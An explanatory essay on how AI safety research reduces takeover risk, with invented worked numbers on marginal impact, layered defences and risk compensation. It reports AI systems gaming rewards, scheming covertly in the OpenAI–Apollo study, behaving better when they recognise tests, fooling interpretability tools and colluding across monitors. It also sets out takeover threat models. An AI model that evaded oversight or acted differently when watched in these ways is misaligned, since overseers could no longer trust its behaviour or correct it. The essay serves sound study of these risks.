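# How AI safety research is meant to help: marginal risk reduction, buying time and long shots

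## What a theory of impact claims, and three ways research might help

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this broad definition, which covers studies of biased algorithms as well as studies of AI-assisted terrorism, but notes that many people in the field use the name only for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The narrow sense is the relevant one here, because people who do or fund this work disagree about how it makes a catastrophe less likely. Some think that many modest improvements add up. Others think research helps mainly by delaying dangerous systems until somebody has a solution. A third group puts its hope in ideas that are unlikely to work but would greatly reduce the risk if they succeeded.

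Some AI safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for making chemical weapons. Some attack a model as an ill-intentioned user would (red-teaming), and some study the computations inside it to learn how it arrives at its answers (interpretability). Others work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges who won, which may be easier than judging the answer directly. Many people in the field work on policy and don't work with models.

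Most AI research aims instead to make systems more capable. The two kinds of research differ in purpose, but their techniques overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a safety method that also makes a better product. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) reviewed 29 directions of technical research that might help humanity survive. They expected people to pursue many of these for reasons unrelated to survival, and they discussed the possible bad side effects of each because they could not guarantee that any of them would help.

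The field worries most about losing control of AI. Takeover risk is the probability that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend end up in control of humanity's future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out the usual argument for taking it seriously. As systems become more capable, they will act with more agency, taking long sequences of actions towards distant goals without human supervision. Those goals may differ from the intended ones. On a small scale, systems that learn from rewards have already found ways to collect the reward without doing the task, or have carried the wrong goal into new surroundings. Since resources are useful for almost any goal, a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gather them at people's expense. People disagree about how likely all this is. But if there is some such risk, how would a piece of research lower it?

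### From a result to a lower probability

A theory of impact describes the steps by which a piece of work is expected to change an outcome. For safety research, there are usually four: researchers get a result, someone adopts it, the adoption changes a system or a decision, and that change makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose a team builds a test for whether a language model is hiding its real aims, and the test works on the models the team has access to. An AI company starts running it on every new model before release. When one model fails, the company holds it back and retrains it, which prevents serious damage that the model would otherwise have done.

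Now suppose the company runs the test, sees the model fail and releases it anyway because a competitor is a month behind. The science is just as good and the company adopted it, but the risk is unchanged. The risk would also be unchanged if the company already had another test that would have caught the same model. Counterfactual impact is what counts, meaning the difference between what happens with the work and what would have happened without it.

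Worse, the test may work on today's models but miss the same fault in stronger ones. Critch and Krueger warn that safety techniques that don't carry over to more powerful systems "could yield a false sense of security". A company that trusts such a test might release a model it would otherwise have withheld, in which case the research would have raised the risk.

One can write the chain as a product:

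impact = P(result) × P(adoption, given the result) × P(changed decision, given adoption) × risk removed by that decision

Because the terms multiply, one term near zero makes the product small, however good the others are. The last term can also be negative, as with the misleading test. The formula leaves out by-products, such as an insight from a failed project that another team uses. For some theoretical work, by-products may be most of the value, and nobody has a good way to estimate them.

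Real research programmes have more links than this. One of the better documented is iterated distillation and amplification, a training proposal in which a person works with several copies of an AI system on questions she could not answer alone. A new system learns to give the resulting answers directly, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new system. For this to produce a safe and powerful AI, the research has to finish before somebody builds a powerful AI by other means. The resulting systems also have to be affordable to train, about as good to run as their competitors, and able to keep improving as far as those competitors do. Finally, any system with the best possible score on the training objective has to at least try to do what its overseers want.

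The plan fails if any of these conditions fails. Even if they all hold, a system can score well in training without adopting the objective as its own goal, and other researchers would have to solve that problem. So a programme can achieve its own aims and still need complementary research before it lowers takeover risk at all.

### Progress, time and difficulty

Nearly every research programme faces the condition about finishing in time, and a very simple model captures it. Let T be the date when AI systems capable of takeover arrive. Let S(T) be the progress that safety research has made by then, and D the level of progress that the problem demands. Safety succeeds if

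S(T) ≥ D

and takeover risk is the probability that progress falls short, P(S(T) < D).

Both T and D are uncertain. Estimates of T go by the name of timelines, and they range from a few years to many decades. D is harder still, because nobody has aligned a system far more capable than people and so nobody knows what it takes. (To align a system is to make it pursue what its makers intend.)

Researchers' disagreements about D often look like disagreements about something else. In a June 2026 post called *PSA*, two people who work on AI safety wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability. Much of the argument in the replies was about whether work on current models counts. One commenter said that lessons about supervising today's systems will probably stay useful as systems grow stronger, and that thinking otherwise would be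 "a huge mistake". Another summarised the opposite view, that what works on current systems reveals little about superintelligent ones, and that researchers who want results now will drift towards methods that work only because the model is weak. The first view fits a world in which a series of ordinary improvements can reach D or get close. The second implies that most visible progress does not count towards S(T).

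The three accounts of how research helps each act on a different part of the model.

- **Marginal risk reduction** adds to S(T). One more unit of work brings about a small fall in the probability of catastrophe, because with D unknown there is always some chance that the extra progress is what carries research over the line.
- **Buying time** moves T. If dangerous systems arrive later, the same people working at the same pace have got further by the time it matters, and so have the institutions that must act on their results.
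- **A long shot** opens a separate way to succeed. It has a low chance of working but would remove much of the risk if it did, even with S(T) far below D. A common name for such a bet is a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the term for one of his own proposals.

If researchers also pursue a long shot, takeover happens only if both ordinary safety work and the long shot fail. The probability of both failing is lower than the probability of ordinary work failing, but how much lower depends on whether the two tend to fail in the same circumstances. For instance, a long shot that needs a cooperative government is worth less if ordinary safety work mostly fails in worlds where governments do not cooperate.

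The model is crude. It treats every shortfall as a takeover, and it treats progress as a single quantity, although a breakthrough in testing may do nothing for a problem in training. It also leaves out adoption, so S(T) makes sense only as progress that developers use. And the parts of the model influence each other. For example, a visible accident could bring money and people into safety research shortly before T and speed it up.

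### Where the three accounts sit on a causal map

The model covers research that has to be ready in advance. A wider view takes in everything that could prevent misaligned AI, that is, AI whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Drawn as a causal map, with arrows from causes to effects, the problem has three ways out:

1. Nobody ever builds machines that can do almost all the information-processing work that people do for a living.
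2. People build such machines and correct course as they go, either because the machines turn out well behaved by default or because engineers can repair each fault as it appears.
3. Researchers learn how to align the machines before they arrive.

Most people in AI safety seem to believe that if anyone builds the machines, they must be aligned in advance. Some mainstream AI researchers, and a few within the safety field, think correcting them along the way will be enough. A permanent worldwide decision not to build them would avoid the problem, but it would take coordination that few people expect.

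The three accounts do not match the exits one to one. Marginal work serves both alignment in advance and correction along the way. For example, a better test for hidden aims helps designers beforehand and helps engineers catch a bad system afterwards. Buying time mostly serves alignment in advance, though a delay that never ends amounts to not building. There are long shots for every exit, such as a new theory that made alignment easy or a lasting global ban.

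Interpretability research might help in several ways. If engineers can see inside a system, they may recognise a bad one and get a second chance to build it properly. What they learn can also improve the design of the next system. An overseer can use the same tools to reward a system for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. Looking inside may also reveal how much nobody understands, which could worry people enough to slow development and so buy time. There are objections to all of these. A system under training may learn to fool the tools, people may not be able to keep up as models grow, and tools made for one kind of AI may be useless on the next. A funder who hears only that interpretability "helps with safety" cannot tell which objections matter, because that depends on how the work is meant to help. For example, tools that fail on the strongest systems might still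 be enough if the aim is to alarm people.

### A running example, and the real size of the field

To compare the three accounts one needs numbers, and the numbers that matter most do not exist. The following are invented:

- 1,000 researchers work on AI safety.
- Five years remain until AI systems capable of takeover arrive.
- The field has already put in 5,000 researcher-years.
- Takeover risk is 30% as things stand, which means if the 1,000 researchers carry on at their present pace until the end.
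- Each doubling of total effort lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Total effort includes both the work already behind the field and the work still to come before the systems arrive.

The result depends most on the last assumption, which is also the least supported. That assumption implies diminishing returns, because each doubling takes more work than the one before.

The number of researchers, at least, can be estimated from real data. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers: 604 in technical research, at 67 active organisations, and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 300 and 100 respectively for 2022. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 showed the technical workforce growing by about 21% a year. A commenter thought the number of people making AI more capable was growing faster, at 30–40% a year.

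These figures are rough estimates. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work for each organisation and then made what he called "an intuitive guess". One commenter noticed that the figures for past years had gone up since the previous edition and inferred that the present count might be 50–100% too low, which would put the technical side somewhere between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that the increase was partly due to the new edition giving every organisation its current size for all the years since its founding, which exaggerates the past figures. That weakens the commenter's inference, but the count still leaves out most people who do safety research at places without a safety label.

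Other estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment, based on his knowledge of the organisations. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to suggest that everyone focused on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. At the low end, the short list in *PSA* of people directly working on aligning superintelligence consisted of one research centre, a newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. The commenter who defended work on current models estimated that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment research.

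The example's figure of 1,000 is about right for technical researchers, though perhaps a little high, and low if it means everyone in the field. The 5,000 researcher-years are also about right. A field that grew by 21% a year until it reached 604 people would have put in roughly 3,500 researcher-years. Adding another year of work and the people the count missed would bring the total closer to 5,000, and including policy work would probably take it above 5,000.

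## Marginal reduction: how small improvements lower the total risk

In the simple model, extra progress matters if it moves research past D, the unknown level needed to solve the problem. The chance of this depends on how far research has already come.

### The S-shaped success curve

A graph of the probability of success against safety progress looks like a stretched S. A little more progress barely helps at the far left, where the problem almost certainly requires much more, or at the far right, where researchers have probably done enough already. The curve climbs steeply in the middle because many of the plausible values of D, the amount of progress needed, lie close together there, so each step forward passes a good share of them.

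A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − m)))

Here S is progress, m is the progress needed for an even chance, and k sets how sharply the curve rises. The slope is k × P × (1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. If one more unit of progress raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, the same unit adds about 0.36 percentage points when the chance is 10% or 90%, and only 0.04 when it is 1%. So someone who gives humanity a 1% chance should expect about one twenty-fifth of the benefit from the same work as someone who gives it a 50% chance. Measured in log-odds, another way of expressing probability, the gain is the same everywhere.

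In the running example, takeover risk is 30%, so the chance of success is 70%. On a logistic curve, the slope at that point is 84% of its maximum, which makes the example a favorable case for marginal work.

Some people who work on AI governance sort possible worlds by whether effort matters. In a "bumper" scenario, things turn out fine whatever anyone does. In a "waterfall" scenario, catastrophe happens whatever anyone does. In a "tightrope" scenario, the outcome depends on how careful people are. They advise planning mostly for the tightrope, since work changes nothing in the other two. This is a sensible way to choose between projects, but it doesn't make the tightrope scenario more likely. If that scenario has a 10% chance of being the real one, a project that would lower risk by one percentage point within it lowers the total risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

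### Why luck and modest effort might be enough

Nobody has measured where on the curve the field stands. The case for placing it in the middle is that takeover is a fairly specific event, and nobody has a conclusive argument that it must happen. In one version of this case, the chance of avoiding takeover is above 10% even if the safety field stops growing and has no surprising insights from now on.

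The argument has two stages. In the first, somebody has to build AI systems of roughly human ability that are safe. This could be very hard or quite easy, depending on facts that nobody knows yet:

- how accurately people can reward good behaviour in training, and how often a system gains by fooling them instead
- whether a system that has read vast amounts of human writing finds it natural to do what its supervisor hopes for, as most people would understand that, or drifts towards whatever earns the reward
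- whether people check each step of the work or only the final outcome, since checking outcomes leaves more room to reward deception by mistake
- whether capable systems tend to form ambitious goals at all

Some of this reasoning, which dates from 2023, is now out of date. The most capable models at the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. That way of training models looked fairly safe. Companies have since used far more reinforcement learning to build models that reason at length, and much of it rewards the final result. The argument already accounted for a change in this direction and counted it as bad news.

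Simple countermeasures could still help with the first stage. Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and have people investigate a random sample of the accusations in depth. They could search hard for inputs that make a model misbehave, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway. They could also train a model on its own internal states, for example by penalising signs of dishonesty in them. This might only teach the model to hide those signs, but a system of roughly human ability may not be good enough at hiding them.

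The second stage begins once safe systems exist. Other developers may still build unsafe ones, and stronger systems will follow. But AI systems can now do some of the safety research, which adds many more workers. They might find an alignment method that takes little extra effort and keeps working as systems get stronger. They might demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict rules. Or they might get so good at finding and repairing security holes that people can contain even very capable AIs. Any of these could leave misaligned systems rare and outnumbered.

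People who make this argument concede that it is easy to think of ways each of these could fail, but they reply that the same is true of most successful human ventures seen from close up, including the eradication of smallpox. An imperfect measure can still reduce risk, as a mosquito net with holes still prevents some malaria. One fairly optimistic alignment researcher thought that several such ways of avoiding the risk were reasonably likely and that any one would be enough. He estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could bring this loss down to 5%.

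Listing ways to avoid doom shows that confidence in doom needs more support than it usually gets. It is much weaker evidence that the chance of success is 50% rather than 10%, and the value of marginal work depends on that difference.

### A playbook instead of a plan

If success could come in many ways, the field can use a playbook, a set of actions that each improve the odds whether or not the others succeed. It does not need a plan in which every step has to work. One such playbook has four parts, and only the first is alignment research in the usual sense.

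A small advance in alignment research could matter if the first human-level systems are only moderately hard to align. A large advance would be a technique cheap enough for any company to use that still works on systems far beyond human ability. Such a technique could be enough even if everything else went badly.

The second part is standards and monitoring. Companies would test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back those they could not show to be safe. Even a vague standard that companies can game does some good, because a company that releases a dangerous model then faces more bad publicity and unhappy employees. It also rewards anyone who finds a good safety method. Strong standards backed by governments could stop dangerous projects altogether. One worry is that standards will slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

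More controversially, the playbook includes helping careful AI companies succeed. A company that keeps up with its competitors and is more worried about AI risk than they are could use its position to reduce that risk, especially if it gained a lead of several months and used its AI systems for alignment research. Many people in the field think such companies do net harm by joining the race.

Finally, a handful of very good information security specialists might make it difficult for a government to steal a finished model. Information security has less potential to solve the whole problem, unless someone builds an environment secure enough to hold a misaligned system that is smarter than people.

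Progress in one area can also help another. For instance, a convincing demonstration that a model was deceiving its trainers would be a research result and would also strengthen the case for standards. On this view, communication, reputation and knowledge of current AI systems matter too, while people who expect to need a miracle tend to value only time and exceptional talent.

### Average and marginal impact

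The simplest way to estimate one researcher's impact is to divide the field's impact by the number of researchers. A 2022 forum estimate did this for cases where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work plausibly matters. It assumed the field has a 10% chance of averting disaster in those cases and divided that by the expected number of people in the field. With 1,000 people, each person's share is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 chance in 10,000.

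A commenter replied that this is an average. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know her marginal impact, the difference between what the field achieves with her and without her, which is lower than the average if returns diminish. A field of 500 people would presumably work on the most promising projects first, so it should have much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 has. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of all the effort so far, adjusted for quality, removes a fixed share of the risk, perhaps 5–10%.

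The running example works in a similar way, with a fall of 5 percentage points per doubling. Past and future work together come to 10,000 researcher-years, and one more researcher for the whole five years brings the total to 10,005:

5 × log₂(10,005 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0036 percentage points

That is about 1 chance in 28,000 of preventing a takeover, a little over a third of the simple average. Most people would still call that a large effect for one person. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, a 1 in 28,000 chance of preventing it would save nearly 290,000 lives in expectation.

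Diminishing returns explain only part of the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 28,000. In the example, the 1,000 researchers will together double total effort over the five years, which lowers the risk by 5 points. That is an average of 0.005 points each, or 1 in 20,000. The rest of the gap comes from crediting the whole field with a 10-point reduction in the first estimate and a 5-point reduction in the second.

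The person who made the 2022 estimate accepted the objection and added a correction based on how much worse the field would do at half its size. Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve could describe what extra talent produces. Returns might even increase for a while, for example when a new hire has the one skill a team lacks.

The assumption about doublings is still used because nobody has a better one. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) used 5% as his default and 3% for sceptics, and said that nobody has measured the figure. He has since acknowledged errors in two of the forecasts behind his final result, so that result is not very reliable, but his adjustment for inexperience does not depend on those forecasts. Using data on Norwegian academics, he counted a beginner as 0.3 of an average researcher for the first two years, 0.7 for the next two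 and 0.8 after that. Five years of a beginner's work then count as 2.8 years of an average researcher's, which lowers the 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 50,000, before any allowance for work that someone else would have done anyway.

### What two forecasters thought

Two forecasters have tried to estimate how much total effort matters. They imagined a company that could build transformative AI within a year and had six months to two years before a rival could deploy its own. They then asked what would happen if half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared, and measured the loss as a share of the chance of success. For example, if risk rose from 20% to 25%, the chance of success would fall from 80% to 75%, a loss of 6.25%.

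One forecaster's answer was 3%, and the other's was 0.4%. The first said that a few months of full-time thought might move their estimate to anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, and the second gave a range of 0.1% to 2%. The highest figure across the two ranges is 100 times the lowest.

Their reasons concern the flat parts of the S-curve. The forecaster who said 3% thought that success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which effort can't change. He raised his estimate while working on the question because he came to think that a lot of work in the final months could decide how well people use AI systems to align stronger ones. The forecaster who said 0.4% thought it fairly unlikely that AI risk is fixable. She also suspected that either far too few or far too many people work on it for their number to make much difference.

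The higher estimate fits the running example well. If half of the 1,000 researchers left today, total effort would reach 7,500 researcher-years instead of 10,000. Risk would be about 2.1 points higher, which is 3% of the 70% chance of success. The lower estimate implies that a doubling removes only about 0.7 points. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. Every row except the first uses the example's 30% risk and 10,000 researcher-years.

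| Assumption | Chance that one more researcher, working for five years, prevents a takeover |
|---|---|
| 10% divided equally among 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk falls by 5 points per doubling | 1 in 28,000 |
| Risk falls by a tenth of its value per doubling | 1 in 44,000 |
| Risk falls by a twentieth of its value per doubling | 1 in 90,000 |
| Half the field leaving costs 0.4% of the chance of success | about 1 in 200,000 |

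The example agrees with the 3% forecast, but that doesn't confirm either one, because the example's numbers are invented and the forecaster called his own estimate very rough.

### Layers of defence that fail together

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. They can train a model to behave well, test it before release, monitor what it does and restrict what it can access. If one layer misses a problem, the next may catch it, which is the most practical reason to think that imperfect methods lower the total risk when combined.

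Suppose there are three layers and each misses 20% of dangerous systems. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of dangerous systems get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Improving one layer so that it misses 10% instead of 20% halves the total to 0.4%. Improving any layer lowers the total, which can be small even if no single layer is very good.

Now suppose that one dangerous system in ten can recognise and evade all three safeguards. Each layer still misses 20% overall, because it also misses a ninth of the other systems. But about 10.1% of dangerous systems now get through all three layers, more than twelve times as many as before. Halving one layer's misses among the other systems barely changes this figure, because nearly all the systems that get through are ones that can evade every layer. Only improvements that address this shared weakness would lower the risk much.

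AI safeguards probably share several weaknesses. A model that can tell when people are watching may pass every behavioural test. Safeguards made of other AI models could fail together if those models cooperate against their supervisors, which might be easier for copies of one model than for models with different designs and aims. Training a model against a safeguard can also make the safeguard unreliable, as when the model learns to fool an interpretability tool.

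One answer is to keep a second tool out of training and use it only for checking. This tool works best if it relies on different signs from the first, so that a model that has learned to look good on the first gains as little as possible on the second. Research of this kind targets the one system in ten in the example, and may be worth far more than improving an existing safeguard.

### Plans that need many things to go right

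Layers of protection help because any one of them may be enough. An AI company's plan can have the opposite structure, where every part must succeed. The company has to align its own systems, check that they are aligned, protect them from theft, and stop or outlast less careful rivals. If a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each 90% likely to be met, it has only about a 35% chance of working.

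Carl Shulman makes a related point about the value of the long-term future in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*. If that value is the product of a great many factors, improving one of them gains less than it may appear to, because all the others still keep the total low. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that this is right for 100 factors but perhaps not for five. He added that one can aim for the cases where society has got everything right except one thing, or look for actions that improve all the factors together.

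The same arithmetic applies to company plans, so marginal work is worth a good deal to a plan that is already fairly sound but almost nothing to a hopeless one. If a plan depends on ten conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, raising one of them to 95% adds nearly 2 percentage points to the chance of success. If each condition has only a 50% chance, the plan has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and making one condition certain raises this to only about 2 in 1,000.

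Even one safeguard can depend on several hidden conditions. Some optimists say that a small chance of catching an AI's deception could deter it if the penalty in training is large. Suppose a system gains 1 point for each deception nobody notices and loses 2 for each one its supervisors catch. If they catch half, the system loses half a point per deception on average. If they think they catch half but really catch 5%, it gains 0.85 points on average.

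Raising the penalty to 20 would make deception lose points on average again. But if the supervisors also mistake 5% of honest work for deception, honest work would lose points on average too, and the system would learn to do nothing useful. So the method needs supervisors who know how much deception they miss and rarely accuse an honest system, and it needs a system that responds to its reward.

This is less discouraging the more separate routes to success there are. Both forecasters added together the chances of several routes. The one who was more pessimistic about the company's chances reached 25% by giving 10% to an unforeseen theoretical insight and 5% to each of three other paths, one of which was a patchwork of existing methods that worked. The other reached 56%, partly because she saw a 10% to 60% chance that AI would do what its developers intend without months of special effort.

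### One result, followed through the chain

A joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is a good example of marginal work because it had a clear aim and a measurable result. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers wanted to find out whether current models do anything like this and whether training could reduce it.

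Nobody can observe a secret agenda directly, so researchers from OpenAI and Apollo counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they tested models in dozens of scenarios and found such behaviour in several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert action before acting.

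eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold drop in both models. So the first step, getting a result, seems to have been achieved. Adoption should also be easier than usual, because a company that trains leading models did the work on its own products. eWeek also mentions plans for more research with Apollo and more staff time for the problem, but neither proves that the method has changed a decision about training or releasing a later model.

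The bigger doubt is how much risk the training removes. A model may behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) discusses counterfactual tests from 2025, in which models took covert actions less often because they reasoned that someone was evaluating them. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests.

 

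In the worst case, the training would have taught o3 only to spot tests, and o3 would have behaved perfectly whenever it spotted one. If it recognised 97% of the scenarios as tests and acted covertly in the rest at the old rate of 13%, the researchers would still have measured 0.4%. Nothing suggests that the truth is this bad, but the headline figures alone cannot rule it out.

Later work makes the problem look harder to avoid. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also covers evidence that as reinforcement learning goes on, models more often mention being tested, even without any training against scheming. In another experiment, researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test, so checking a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion is not enough.

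The training is a useful extra layer of defence if most of the drop is real. But if the drop comes mostly from the model recognising that it is being tested, this layer fails in the same cases as every other behavioural test, and a company that trusted the numbers could be worse off.

### Does partial work leave the hard core untouched?

Work on current models may not carry over to superintelligence. A stronger version of this objection is that alignment has a hard central problem that ordinary improvements do not solve. Most current methods depend on people, or AI systems they trust, recognising bad behaviour. On this view, a system far more intelligent than its overseers could get round all these methods, so making them somewhat better would not help.

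People commonly give three reasons for expecting a hard core to decide the outcome. AI systems may outgrow their supervisors so fast that there is never a period with safe systems of roughly human ability. They may be unable to reach even human ability without having ambitious and misaligned goals. Or attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if well-behaved ones greatly outnumbered them.

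Defenders of marginal work find each of these three plausible but less than 50% likely. Even so, the chance that at least one is true could be well above 50%. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, it would be 78%. They are probably not independent, which would lower the figure.

A better reply is that today's methods only have to work on the first systems that can do useful alignment research, not on superintelligence. Large numbers of those systems could then work on the hard core of the problem. Even the forecaster who gave the company a 25% chance accepted much of this. He was more than 95% confident that the company would eventually need an AI it could trust with the whole future, but the most promising paths he saw all relied on a lot of help from AI. The weak point is handing the research over to AI, because people would have to judge work on a problem they had failed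 to solve themselves.

Practical work may also lead to the missing theory. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel to get better data and flew each new glider as a kite before anyone rode in it. In these trials they found control problems that they had to understand in order to solve. The two forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, though they thought the company should still ultimately aim for conceptual insight. The comparison is limited because the Wrights could crash a glider and try again, which may not be possible after a serious AI failure.

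The more likely the objection is to be right, the more it lowers the estimate. Suppose the example's 5 points per doubling apply only if the problem has no hard core that ordinary work can't solve. If a hard core is as likely as not, one more researcher's chance of preventing a takeover falls from 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 56,000. If it is 90% likely, the chance falls to 1 in 280,000.

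## How safety work can be offset or do harm

The estimates so far assume that when somebody does more safety work, everyone else carries on as before. In practice, companies, governments and other researchers react, and a reaction that cancels part of the benefit is called an offset.

The size of the offset depends partly on who acts first. *Notes on risk compensation*, an economic analysis that uses AI as its main example, compares two cases. If an AI company settles its plans before outsiders add safety work, the extra work makes the system safer. If the outsiders go first, the company may respond by doing less safety work of its own or building something more powerful. Real cases fall somewhere in between, because companies adjust, but only after a delay.

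### Work that a company would have done anyway

A model that helps criminals or embarrasses its maker can lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. So even a company that cares only about profit will pay for some safety work. It will keep paying until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable.

Suppose such a company would pay for 100 researcher-years of work on stopping users from tricking its model into giving dangerous instructions. If a charity pays for 20 researcher-years of the same work and publishes the results, the company needs only 80 more to reach the level it wanted, so the total is still 100. The charity has in effect saved the company the cost of 20 researcher-years, and some of that money will probably go towards more capable models. Any other company that uses the results saves money too. To raise the total,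 the charity would have to pay for more than 100 researcher-years.

The same reasoning applies to jobs. If a researcher takes a safety job that someone almost as good would otherwise have filled, her impact is only the difference between what the two of them would have done in it. If four fifths of her work would have happened without her, the chance of preventing a takeover in the running example falls from 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 140,000.

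But companies have much weaker commercial reasons to work on some problems than on others. A model that hides its aims might cause no complaints until it is too late, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Research on such problems therefore replaces little work that companies would have done anyway. Who does the work may also matter, because someone who worries about catastrophe is less likely to accept a fix that improves a test score but leaves the model deceptive. Some companies may also spend more on preventing catastrophe than they need to protect their profits.

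Whether a safety project adds to what others would do anyway also changes over time. Commercial interest in safety grew after July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A project that nobody else would have done in 2024 might now duplicate work that a company would finish within months.

Policy work can provoke a similar reaction, since technology companies can spend more on lobbying when campaigners do. This probably cancels only part of the campaigners' effect, because lobbying costs money and each extra dollar achieves less than the last.

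### Safer systems, pushed further

People often take more risks with something that has become safer, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites Sam Peltzman's well-known 1975 conclusion that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence seems especially strong for NASCAR, the American stock car racing series.

If researchers find a method that makes a model of a given ability less dangerous, an AI company can release a more capable model, or deploy the same one more widely, without taking on more risk than it accepted before. The company would do so to compete with its rivals, and the risk would go back up.

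Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model to describe this, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it. The model centres on a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. To get more performance, the company has to accept less safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so the same performance becomes safer, but the company can then move along the new curve towards more performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a related model in which competitors divide their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

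For small risks, a simplified version is:

risk = hazard per unit of capability × capability

Suppose the hazard is 2% per unit of capability and a company deploys a system with 10 units, so the risk is 20%. Researchers then halve the hazard to 1% per unit, and the company doubles capability to 20 units. The system is more powerful, but the risk is still 20%. If the company had stopped at 15 units, the risk would be 15%, which is half the reduction it would have gained by staying at 10 units.

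Why would a company go all the way to 20? *Notes on risk compensation* answers this with a model of a single company that has no competitors. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the system, and let the chance of avoiding catastrophe be e^(−C/S). The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It chooses C to maximise

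e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or no AI if S is smaller than k. If k is 0, then C equals S, so doubling the safety work doubles capability and leaves the risk unchanged. That risk is 63%, which is absurdly high. It comes from assuming that the company is indifferent between having no AI and a catastrophe, and that the value of more capability has no limit.

If k is positive, the result is stranger. The table sets k at 1 and compares a company that can always gain from more capability with one that can't go beyond 3 units.

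| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Risk | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 3 | 17% |
| 32 | 31 | 62% | 3 | 9% |

Without a limit, safety work always makes catastrophe more likely, because it makes people willing to use a technology they would otherwise consider too dangerous. With a limit, it raises the risk at first and then lowers it. Aircraft seem to have followed the second pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. But once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, since a pilot gains very little by flying recklessly. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, which may be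 why compensation is so strong in NASCAR.

Trager and colleagues' model also has a limit, a level of performance beyond which further gains cost too much. Reckless companies are already at that limit and have little reason to go past it, so safety improvements reduce the risk they create. Companies that hold back for safety reasons can still raise performance, and small safety improvements may only encourage them to do so. For these companies, only the largest improvements are sure to reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that safety research may therefore be most useful when companies don't care about safety. In this model a safety improvement can also raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

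Competition between AI companies looks more like racing than commercial flying, because a slightly better model can win customers. But risk compensation also requires people to take more risks when the danger falls. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether they do. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk, and the main finding was that falling behind drove unsafe choices. If falling behind is what makes people reckless, lowering the risk may lead to less extra risk-taking than the simple models predict.

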